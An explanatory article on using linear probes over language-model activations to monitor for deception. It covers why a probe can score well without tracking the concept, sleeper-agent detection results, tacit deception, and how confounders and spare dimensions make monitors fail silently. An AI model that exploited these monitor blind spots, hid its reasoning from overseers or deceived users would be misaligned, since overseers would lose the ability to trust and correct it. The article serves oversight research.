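# Monitoring AI Models for Concepts They May Not Represent

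## Probes, discovered features and what it means to represent a concept

Activation monitoring means inspecting the numbers an AI model computes internally while it runs, to catch behaviour that its written output may not reveal. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions and wants to be alerted whenever the model deceives one of them. Staff or a second model reading the transcripts could miss a good lie, because it looks much like a true answer. Since the company runs the model on its own machines, it can also record the model's internal numbers as each answer is produced. Its engineers collect examples of deceptive and honest answers and train a small program to tell the two apart from those numbers alone. The program may do very well on new examples similar to these even if it has learned to detect something other than deception.

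### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a new list of numbers for every token, using the lists from the layer below. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives the sizes of two small open models: Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, and Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584. A 500-token answer from the Llama model therefore produces 16,000 activations, or about 65 million unlabeled numbers.

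A probe is a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether a concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) names Alain and Bengio's 2017 work as an early and influential example. They trained linear classifiers, separately from the network under study, to measure how much task-relevant information was available at each layer.

1. They collect texts and label each one, 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest.
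2. They run every text through the model and record the activation h at a chosen layer and token, often the last token.
3. They fit the formula p = σ(w·h + b). Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts w and b until p comes out near 1 for the deceptive texts and near 0 for the honest ones. The language model itself does not change.
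4. They choose a threshold for p above which the alarm sounds.

Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies. For the Llama model, the engineers fit 4,097 numbers, so the probe adds very little computation to running a model with eight billion parameters.

The method can work well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Bürger and colleagues trained a classifier on true and false statements and, after preprocessing the activations, distinguished unambiguous truths from falsehoods with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Activations from the middle layers worked best. In later layers, the information had either disappeared or taken a form that a linear classifier could not separate.

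A simpler recipe skips the fitting. The engineers average the activations of the deceptive texts, average those of the honest texts, and subtract:

w = mean(h | deceptive) − mean(h | honest)

This difference-of-means probe scores a new text as w·h. Its direction can differ from that of a fitted probe even when the two perform alike. *Decodable but Not Corrected* found that fitted probes and contrast vectors pointed in different directions but sorted a model's failures in medical use into three types with almost the same accuracy (51.2% and 51.5%). Good accuracy therefore does not identify a single direction as the one where a model represents a concept.

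### Scoring an alarm

A measure that recurs in the literature on monitoring is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe gives four deceptive answers the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest answers the scores 0.7, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The deceptive answer scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.9.

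AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an alarm uses only one. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches three of the four deceptive answers and wrongly flags one of the five honest ones. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is therefore 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers that rate to zero, but the probe then misses a second deceptive answer.

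In deployment, the false positive rate often matters more than the AUROC because harmless cases vastly outnumber harmful ones. If 100 of a million answers are deceptive, a monitor that catches 90 of them with a 1% false positive rate also flags about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

A detector can score highly with very limited training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. The detector was a difference of means over short contrasting exchanges. In one, for example, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous and the answer is yes; in its copy, the answer is no. These exchanges contained no trigger and no harmful act, yet the detector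 picked out triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to triggered and ordinary inputs lying so far apart in activation space that many different directions separate them. If so, the near-perfect score is weak evidence that this particular direction represents danger.

### Starting from the concept or from the model

All of this is top-down monitoring, in which the overseer names a concept and then trains a detector for it. In bottom-up discovery, researchers collect unlabeled activations from a broad range of text, look for recurring patterns, and then examine what each pattern responds to and name it. Sparse autoencoders work this way, breaking each activation into a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Activation verbalizers, which are models trained to describe an activation in ordinary language, also don't require the overseer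 to choose a concept in advance.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe one approach as starting with the parts of a network and asking what role each plays, and the other as starting with a role and looking for the part that fills it. In their view, probes are limited because they can find only concepts that researchers are already looking for and can define precisely enough to label.

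### Decodable, represented, used

Reports on probes often conflate three claims. The weakest is that a concept is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict its label from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept as a unit, meaning that the model's own computation sets the value of a feature (an internal direction or component) that responds to the concept. The strongest is that the model uses the concept, so that changing the feature changes what the model does.

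A concept can be decodable even when both of the stronger claims are false. For example, take two yes-or-no facts about a sentence: a, that it is in French, and b, that it mentions a date. The property "one or the other, but not both" equals a + b − 2ab, where ab is 1 only if both facts hold. Suppose a model has signals for a, b and ab. A linear probe can then recover "one but not both" perfectly by adding the first two signals and subtracting twice the third, even though nothing in the model stands for that property and nothing later in the model depends on it.

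*Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that such combinations are commonly readable from real models, and works through a toy network in which they arise. In that network, reading out a combination takes weights more than three times as large as reading out a plain feature does. Ordinary probe training penalises large weights, so it tends to favour the plain feature where both would fit the data. This makes it more likely, but not certain, that a probe will pick out something the model itself computes.

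A probe's failure to decode a concept is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* stresses that a linear probe can miss information that only a more complex classifier could extract.

To find out whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to intervene. One method, amnesic probing, erases the probe's direction from the activation and lets the model carry on:

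h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If behaviour changes after information is erased, that information probably mattered. An unchanged result is inconclusive because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution. Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing it. In the best-known success, Arditi and colleagues shifted models towards or away from refusing requests by intervening along a difference-of-means direction for refusal.

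Other concepts do worse on such tests. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects on a grid. In the final layers, a probe on an image patch containing one object could recover the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activation with one from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers they found the reverse. Replacing the activations of some patches could change the answer, even though the probe recovered the count from those patches poorly. A plausible explanation, which Huang and Chang offer as preliminary, is that by the final layers the model had already gathered the count elsewhere, so a probe could still read it from the patch but the model no longer used it there.

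Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models to close nested brackets in the right order. Nesting depth was decodable, but removing the relevant directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the model's attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points. Further interventions showed that the decoded directions help to determine where the attention goes, so they are not unused.

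Results for truthfulness, which is closer to what the company cares about, are mixed. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to rank the model's features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the True/False answer was to it. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, while chance would produce fewer than one. The probe therefore picked up some of what drives the answer, but most of the features it weighed heavily were not among those that most affected the answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap narrowed to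 12% against 8.5% when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other.

Probes can also help an overseer by decoding information that is missing from a model's output, which is the reason to monitor activations at all. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials that the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate.

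Part of the confusion comes from the word "represent", which means different things in different fields. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found that some researchers apply it to any internal state that carries information, others only to information in a form the system could use, and others only to information the system does use. In their example, the texture of a maze's walls may be easy to decode from a rat's brain but have no effect on where the rat runs. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set three demanding criteria for language models, including that the model must use the information to perform the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criteria to a particular task makes the resulting claims less general.

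### Why overseers start from named concepts

The company's practical problem is that fitting a probe always returns a direction, whether the model has one unit for deception, several that people would group together, or none. This leaves open what a monitor detects when the overseer's concept is not one of the model's.

One view is that, for monitoring, it hardly matters whether the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues, who otherwise warn against drawing causal conclusions from probes, argue that a safety filter only needs to detect, which it can do without any account of the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues accept a signal that is only correlated with the concept, provided the correlation holds on new data. An overseer relying on such a signal cannot check that condition for situations that have not yet come up.

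There are still good reasons to begin with named concepts. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list monitoring as mainly a task for supervised techniques, which learn a concept the researcher has chosen from labelled examples. Many of the things worth watching for, such as toxicity, are known beforehand, and a probe uses little enough compute to screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a slower, more reliable monitor. They rank unsupervised techniques as useful but lower priority for monitoring, except for catching anomalous behaviour that nobody has thought to name.

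*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier raised the opposing worry that neural networks need not use concepts people would recognise, and that a top-down search may miss the ones they do use. Its main evidence was AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, from which Schut and colleagues had extracted chess concepts that do not occur in human games. Expert players could grasp these concepts when taught them, but had difficulty learning those that conflicted with accepted ideas of good play. However, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while language models learn from human writing, so their concepts may well be closer to ours.

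## How a model can lack the concept an overseer names

A language model may learn concepts from human writing that resemble ours, but monitoring requires a closer match. For example, a company that wants to catch its model deceiving customers needs an internal signal that is present when the model deceives someone and absent when it doesn't.

### One variable, or none

Monitoring is easier when a single internal variable matches a description we would give of the model's state of mind. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, call this a simple correspondence. Their example is the refusal direction. Engineers can replace "the model has decided to refuse", which describes the model as if it were a person, with a measurement of one quantity. A probe trained on refused and answered requests should find this direction, or one close to it, as long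 as the examples vary enough in other respects. Researchers can then confirm the match by shifting the activation along that direction, as Arditi and colleagues did.

A model may lack the concept entirely. Suppose a company adopts a new refund rule after the model's training has ended, and wants an alarm whenever the model promises a refund that breaks it. Unless the rule appears in the prompt, the model has no internal variable that represents breaking it. A probe may still reconstruct the rule from things the model does represent, such as the price and the date of purchase. Or it may detect something that happened to accompany forbidden refunds in its training examples, such as customer anger. If the activations contain neither kind of information, the probe will do no better than guessing on new cases.

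A concept can also be missing on the human side. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. Their example of a concept that only machines have comes from move 37 of the second game in the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a move by AlphaGo that surprised expert players. They suggest that the program had recognized a pattern on the board for which people had no concept, and that the general idea behind the move is still unexplained. Top-down monitoring cannot detect such a concept because nobody knows how to label examples of it.

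### Encoded, but not along a line

Because a linear probe reads only one direction, it can miss a concept that the activation encodes in some other way.

Take the simplest kind of lie, in which the model affirms a statement it has registered as false or denies one it has registered as true. Let t be 1 if the model has registered the statement as true and 0 otherwise, and let a be 1 if its answer affirms the statement. Suppose the activation contains a signal for each of these but none for their product. A linear probe scores an answer as w₁t + w₂a + b, which gives:

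- w₁ + w₂ + b for affirming a truth (honest)
- b for denying a falsehood (honest)
- w₁ + b for denying a truth (a lie)
- w₂ + b for affirming a falsehood (a lie)

The scores for the two honest answers add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for the two lies, so no choice of weights can put both lies above both honest answers. If the four cases are equally common, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights, even though a well-placed threshold can reach 75% accuracy by classifying three of the four cases correctly. A probe with one extra layer could compute the missing product and separate the cases perfectly, but a more flexible probe is also better at learning distinctions that the model itself never makes.

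Relations between things raise a similar difficulty. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) asks whether neural networks have structure beyond a "bag of features", since most computer programs use data structures far more complex than sets. In the company's case, "the customer lied to the model" and "the model lied to the customer" contain the same elements. If the model represents who lied to whom by how it arranges those elements, a probe that detects only the presence of a lie will flag both.

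It is unclear how often this happens. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes two claims that researchers often conflate. The weak claim, which Smith considers well supported, is that networks represent many things as directions in activation space. The strong claim, that they represent everything this way, is much more speculative. A linear probe is therefore sensible to try first, and engineers have some reason to try a more complex probe if the result is poor.

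### A neighbour with a different boundary

The model may also have a concept very close to the overseer's but with a different boundary. The name "schmarmful intent" for such a concept comes from the online discussion of Google DeepMind's experiment on detecting harmful intent. For example, a model might have no feature for harmful intent as the test data define it, but have one for schmarmful intent, which has a correlation of 0.98 with it.

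If each label applies to half of the examples, a correlation of 0.98 means that the two labels differ on 1% of them. A probe that found the model's own feature would then be 99% accurate, and the engineers would have little reason to suspect a problem. But the remaining 1% may have something in common. For example, the model's category may depend partly on a menacing tone, and so leave out a polite request for help tracking down a former partner. People who want harmful help have good reason to search for wordings that get through, so the two concepts could differ far more often in use than in the test.

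Whether the engineers should prefer the model's concept or their own depends on what the monitor is for. The same discussion includes an analogy to a general who recruits foreign troops with a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding their idea helps the general predict what they will do, but it helps less if the general needs them to behave honourably in the general's own sense. A monitor that forecasts whether the model will refuse a request should likewise read the model's own category, while one that enforces the company's policy needs the company's category. For enforcement, a probe that combines several features may fit better than any single feature in the model. A detector for schmarmful intent would carry over very well to new data, but it would still detect the model's category rather than the company's. This weakens the common hope that detectors built from discovered features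 will carry over better because they use the model's own concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues expect mismatches like this almost everywhere, even where a model and a person seem to share a concept. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found that the activity of a single unit in a network correlated reasonably well with the sentiment of a text, and the unit became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather use a new name, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", to remind researchers that what the unit tracks probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways they have yet to work out.

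A model's concept may not always have an exact boundary. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office and says that they left their keycard at home. One could describe them as believing that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface. Several such descriptions fit everything the person does, and there may be no deeper fact about which is right. If human beliefs are this imprecise, a model's concept of harm may be too.

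### A concept spread over narrower features

An overseer's word can also be coarser than any concept in the model. Lewis Smith asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of the various breeds, and whether a network should have a feature for the whole, the parts, or both. The same questions apply to "harm", which is a much looser word.

Suppose the model has no general feature for harm but has narrower ones for violence (v), weapons (g) and fraud (f). Each ranges from 0 to 1, and their directions are at right angles to each other, so a probe can weight them separately. The engineers label requests about violence and weapons as harmful and requests about cooking and travel as harmless, but none of their examples involves fraud.

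During fitting, each step changes the fraud weight in proportion to the sum of (p − y)·f over the training examples, where p is the probe's output and y is the correct label. Since f is close to 0 in every example, the sum is close to 0 whatever the labels are, and the weight hardly moves. The usual penalty on large weights also keeps it small. The engineers might end up with this probe:

z = 4v + 3g + 0.1f − 2, p = σ(z), with an alarm when p is above 0.5

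| Request | v | g | f | z | p | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to injure someone with a knife (harmful) | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.98 | yes |
| A fake invoice to trick a pensioner (harmful) | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | −1.9 | 0.13 | no |
| A pancake recipe (harmless) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 | 0.12 | no |
| How to carve a roast with a long knife (harmless) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | −1.7 | 0.15 | no |
| Tactics in a medieval battle (harmless) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.77 | yes |

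The model's fraud feature is almost at its maximum for the fake invoice, but the probe scores the request only slightly above a pancake recipe. Any threshold low enough to catch the invoice also flags the question about carving a roast. The AUROC on these five requests is 0.67. If the engineers had tested the probe only on more examples of violence, weapons, cooking and travel, they could have seen a perfect score.

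Adding fraud to the training data would help. With a fraud weight of 4, the invoice would score 0.86. But the engineers would also have to think of stalking, poisoning and every other kind of harm that the model represents with a separate feature, and they can't use a probe trained on the word "harm" to find the kinds they have left out.

Knowledge of a single fact can also be scattered. Angelou and Smith raise the possibility that a network implements its knowledge of one fact with three slightly different algorithms, depending on how a question is phrased. A probe trained on one phrasing could then miss the fact when the question is phrased differently.

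### Regularities that no variable stands for

In each of these cases except outright absence, an engineer with perfect tools could point to something inside the model, even if it didn't match the overseer's concept neatly or was split into parts. The most awkward possibility is that the model behaves just as if it had the concept, but nothing inside it represents the concept.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a chess program that a rival program's designer had criticized for wanting to get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent who knew of this habit could plan to chase the queen around the board. Yet the program contained no instruction or stored goal about bringing out the queen. The habit resulted from many calculations that served other purposes. Such a habit is a tacit representation, meaning a regularity in behaviour that no single internal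 variable stands for.

Dennett built a general account of belief on cases like this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains, we can predict a system from the laws of physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. In his view, a system has a belief if its behaviour falls into a pattern that we can capture fairly simply with the intentional stance but not with the other two methods. The belief doesn't have to be written down anywhere in the system. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine therefore has beliefs, odd as that sounds.

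Dennett also argued that some knowledge must be tacit, and Lewis Smith applies this argument to neural networks. Suppose a player decides how to move a knight by consulting a mental picture of the board. The player still has to work out how the knight may move on the mental board, which is much the same problem as before. If the player looks up a stored rule, something must then apply the rule. The chain has to end in machinery that simply behaves in the right way. Smith's modern example is AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Some judgements about a position can be read from the network. But if the program prefers one move because a search 200 moves deep came out in its favour, the only variable to be found may be the one that records the choice, because the reasons are spread over the whole search.

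Smith and colleagues apply the argument to deception detectors using two imaginary systems. The first is an enormous lookup table that stores a response to every input. Some of the responses are lies by any outside standard, but the table's internal addresses contain no pattern that would let a classifier trained on some of the lies predict the rest. The second is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it attacks. An opponent could learn to expect these moves, but the program needs no "discovered attack" feature because its search could produce each one separately. Smith and colleagues say that this exact mechanism is not very plausible in language models, and they use it to prove that such systems are possible. They add that a model that reasons in hidden activations instead of written words might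 work in a somewhat similar way.

Angelou and Smith explain why deception in particular might be tacit. Calling a system strategically deceptive is an intentional description, which attributes beliefs and aims to the system. It says that the system believes one thing, wants someone to believe another, and acts accordingly. Probes and sparse autoencoders produce algorithmic descriptions of how the system carries out a task. We have no general account of how the two kinds of description are related, and Angelou and Smith think that even much better tools for finding features would not provide one. They borrow an analogy from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The university is the way all of these are organized. Someone who finds a model's features for facts, people and plans,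 and then asks which one is the deception, could be making the same mistake.

Philosophers have raised a similar problem about human minds. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, imagines a woman named Cynthia who believes there is beer in her fridge. She also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles, that some of the beer is cheap, that at least three bottles are in the door, and so on. Varying nine such details, with ten values each, gives a billion related beliefs. If her mind stored even 1% of them separately, it would need ten million entries for this one trivial subject. The traditional answer is that she stores a few core beliefs and quickly derives the others when she needs them. Schwitzgebel objects that cognitive science offers no evidence for a sharp division between stored and derived beliefs, and that it is hard to see how anyone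 could test for one.

Schwitzgebel equates belief with a set of dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead defend stored representations, arguing that theories based on them explain psychological findings that his view cannot. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the broad outline of the representational picture, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This dispute about people doesn't settle how language models work, but it raises the possibility for the company that a belief crucial to a lie, such as "this customer doesn't know that the fee is refundable", exists only as something the model could work out from other information.

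### What a monitor could still detect

Even if deception is tacit, the company's probe may still be of some use. The chess program that brings its queen out early, for example, might rate positions partly by the number of squares its pieces can reach. The queen can usually reach more squares than any other piece, so bringing it out would raise the rating. A probe trained on the program's internal numbers could predict early queen moves quite well by reading that part of the rating, but it would give a false alarm whenever moving a different piece added as many reachable squares. A tacit regularity can leave traces that a probe can decode, and the practical risk is that those traces may not match the behaviour in new situations.

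Smith and colleagues similarly say that a detector needs an internal state that reliably accompanies lying, but that this state could be a by-product that doesn't help cause the lie. They mention that a feature distinguishing true from false statements, regardless of who makes them, would be a useful input to a lie detector. They also note that strategic deception still had another kind of common mechanism in 2025, because models could rarely carry out a complicated deceptive plan without first writing it down in their reasoning. They expect cruder forms of deception, such as a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, to have separate mechanisms with little in common.

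The lookup table is also less worrying than it sounds. Smith and colleagues point out that a table of the possible outputs of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for every possible input would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real model has to reuse the same computations across many situations, which makes shared causes more likely. But it might reuse them at a lower level than deception, just as a chess program uses the same search to find both discovered attacks and quiet defensive moves.

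This suggests looking for the lower level directly. Angelou and Smith propose breaking strategic deception down into abilities that it probably requires:

- a model of the world, including what other agents believe
- a model of itself, including whether it is currently in training or in use
- a model of the user
- the pursuit of long-term goals
- reasoning that it keeps hidden from its overseers

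Evidence already exists for some of these abilities. For instance, language models can infer a user's age, gender, education and social position from a conversation. These abilities also appear constantly in ordinary use, so engineers can collect examples of them and train classifiers without waiting for a model to scheme.

But honest work requires most of the same abilities. A good tutor tracks a student's false beliefs, just as a swindler tracks a victim's. Suppose that three of these abilities are active in 30%, 20% and 10% of honest answers, independently of each other. All three would then be active together in 0.6% of honest answers, or about 6,000 in a million. If 100 answers in that million were deceptive and the combined monitor caught every one, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be correct. The combined monitor could still select answers for closer review, but it wouldn't be a deception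 detector. Angelou and Smith also consider it quite plausible that some of the important component abilities are tacit too.

It would also be hard to show that a concept is tacit, because a search that finds nothing could have missed an encoding too complex for its probes. Angelou and Smith leave open what evidence would point to tacit representation. Their work shares an author with that of Smith and colleagues and that of Lewis Smith alone, and all three rest mainly on arguments about what is possible. None of them demonstrates tacit deception in a language model.

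These arguments are a reason not to be reassured when a monitor detects nothing. Lewis Smith writes that searching for features may work perfectly well for finding examples of worrying behaviour, and distinguishes this from trying to guarantee safety by cataloguing every feature and checking that none is dangerous. That guarantee assumes that everything a model can do has its own feature. In a later review of the essay, Smith thought it had been too cautious and that its title should have said "is wrong" instead of "could be wrong".

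### Whether models converge on human concepts

On a more hopeful view, these mismatches shrink as models improve. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is, roughly, that the structure of the world will lead very different minds to similar concepts. The platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues is that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on a shared model of reality. If people share that model too, AI systems should increasingly represent the concepts an overseer names.

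Critics reply that models may resemble each other because they learn from similar data with similar methods, and that the data describe the world at a human scale and through human theories. This is a serious objection to the claim that models are converging on reality itself. It is a weaker objection to the case for monitoring, because the data that language models share is human writing.

Hewitt and colleagues reject a simpler argument for convergence. The argument is that language models have quickly come to share more human concepts, progressing in a few years from barely coherent paragraphs to poetry, code and emails, so further scaling might close the gap. They object, first, that changing one apparently meaningless word in a prompt can still alter a model's response drastically, in ways that nobody can explain in human terms. Second, as machines overtake people, they are likely to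 acquire concepts that people lack, so a gap that narrowed as models approached human ability would widen again once they passed it.

Their second reason is persuasive for fields such as Go, where a program can discover things that no player knows. It applies less clearly to deception or fraud, which people have described in great detail and which an overseer defines by human standards anyway. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that existing words could probably describe any machine concept if the description were long enough. They object that such descriptions are too cumbersome to use, as describing a house would be if English had no word for it. Their vocabulary argument is therefore mostly about efficient communication, and it leaves open whether a patient overseer could describe what a model has learned.

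One proposal for bridging human and model vocabularies is to add new words. In a proof of concept, researchers left a language model's weights unchanged and trained only the vectors for a few invented words, using examples of preferred responses. One word conveyed a human idea of how long an answer should be, and another stood for the model's own notion of a good response. An overseer might use the same approach to teach a model a missing concept instead of searching for it. However, a word that steers a model's answers when it appears in a prompt is not yet a detector of what the model does unprompted.

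Even complete convergence would not guarantee that the company could detect when the model itself is deceiving a customer. A model trained on thousands of novels and court reports very likely has a concept of deception, in the sense that it can recognize a liar in a story. But it may not apply that concept to its own conduct, and a probe trained on texts about liars may find only the concept the model uses when reading about them.

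## How a probe can be accurate without tracking its concept

A probe often scores well even when the model lacks the concept an overseer has named, so engineers may not notice the problem. This happens for two reasons. Activations have so many dimensions that a probe can fit almost any labels on a small training set. They also usually contain a confounder, meaning another property that correlates with the concept in the engineers' examples. Testing on new examples exposes a probe that has only memorized its training set, but not one that detects a confounder, because new examples from the same source tend to contain the same correlation.

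### Spare dimensions

If three points on a sheet of paper are not all in one line and each is labelled 0 or 1, a straight line can separate the 0s from the 1s for all eight possible labellings. With four points at the corners of a square, a line can do this for 14 of the 16 labellings. The two exceptions are those that label one diagonally opposite pair 0 and the other pair 1. If one corner is lifted off the paper, a flat plane can separate the points for all 16.

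The same happens with activations. A linear probe on activations of d numbers can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 examples, as long as the examples have no special alignment, such as three points on one line. For N examples, the number of labellings it can fit is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

out of 2^N, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is exactly half of all labellings when N = 2(d + 1), or 8,194 examples for the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-3.1-8B activation. The change around that point is abrupt. A probe can fit practically every labelling of 7,500 examples and practically no labelling of 9,000.

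If engineers labeled 1,000 recorded answers by coin toss, a probe could still reach 100% accuracy on them. It would then score about 50% on another 1,000 labeled the same way. Perfect training accuracy on a set this small is therefore no evidence that the activations contain the concept.

Even datasets that look large can be small enough for a probe to memorize. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built sets of 8,296 to 15,350 short texts for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They trained on 70% of each set, or about 5,800 and 7,200 texts for the two smallest. A probe with 4,096 inputs could fit nearly any labels on that many texts. However, they tested their probes on held-out texts, where memorizing doesn't help. As a further check, they compressed the activations until each probe had fewer than 80 parameters, and accuracy remained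 good.

A small training set is acceptable if the engineers test the probe on other data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonesty on between one and ten positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples, which are easy to collect, raised the held-out AUROC of their best probes by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. But when they tested the email spam probes on text messages, the gain shrank to about 0.01, and the probes caught slightly less spam at a false positive rate of 1%. A probe's accuracy on held-out data from one source may not extend to data from another.

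### A confounder that agrees with the concept 95% of the time

The company's model does not represent the new refund rule, but suppose it does represent the customer's anger. The engineers gather 1,000 promises of a refund, half of which break the rule. Because the staff found most of the forbidden promises by reading complaints, the customer was angry in 475 of the 500 forbidden cases and only 25 of the 500 permitted ones. A probe trained on these examples will detect anger, and its accuracy will always equal the rate at which anger matches the label.

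| Where the engineers use the probe | Anger matches the label | Forbidden promises flagged | Permitted promises flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the training examples, or new ones from the same source | 95% | 475 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 95% |
| Where anger has nothing to do with the rule | 50% | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 50% |
| Where polite customers ask for most of the forbidden refunds and angry ones for refunds they are owed | 10% | 50 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 10% |

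The probe is the same in all three rows. If the engineers set aside 200 of their examples for testing, they would see the figure in the first row and might well deploy the probe.

Without a confounder to detect, the probe would have clearly failed on the held-out examples, and the engineers would have gone back to their data or given up. Because the probe could detect anger instead, it scored well even though the concept was just as absent. The more closely a confounder matches the labels, the less reason anyone has to look for it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) also distinguish obvious failures from hidden ones and regard the hidden ones as the harder problem.

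A confounder can also distort a probe when the model does represent the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even if the concept's signal alone separates the training examples perfectly. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximize the margin, which is the distance from the dividing line to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if it is trained for long enough on examples that a line can separate, with no penalty on large weights.

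Suppose an activation contains a concept signal c and a confounder signal k. Subtle positive examples have c = 1 and k = 1, blatant ones have c = 4 and k = −1, and the negative examples are their mirror images. A probe that used only c would make no errors and have a margin of 1. A probe that weighted c and k equally would also make no errors, but its margin would be √2 (about 1.41), so fitting for the largest margin selects it. That probe then misclassifies a new positive example with c = 1 and k = −2, which a probe on c alone would have classified correctly. The confounder only had to match the label on the subtle examples, which are nearest the decision boundary.

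The harm a confounder does depends on its strength. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between pairs of these properties in the training data. Probes on two small language models identified the properties about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, but did worse at higher ones. If two yes-or-no properties each apply to half of the examples and agree in 95% of them, their correlation is 0.9, well above that level. The experiment was also a favourable case for probing, because both models did encode the properties.

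### Probes trained without their concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how accurate a probe can be when it relies only on confounders. They used ResNet50, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For each of 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. The activations had far more dimensions than there were images, and all 148 probes separated their training images perfectly. On 200 held-out images per object, the probes' accuracy averaged 81%.

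They then trained a second probe for each object. For horses, the procedure was:

1. Run the ordinary horse probe on further images that contain no horse.
2. Keep 50 that it wrongly labels as horses.
3. Train a new probe with these 50 false positives as the "horse" examples.
4. Test both probes on the same held-out images, half of which really do contain horses.

The new probes had no examples of their concept, yet they averaged 74%. Their directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 to those of the ordinary probes, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

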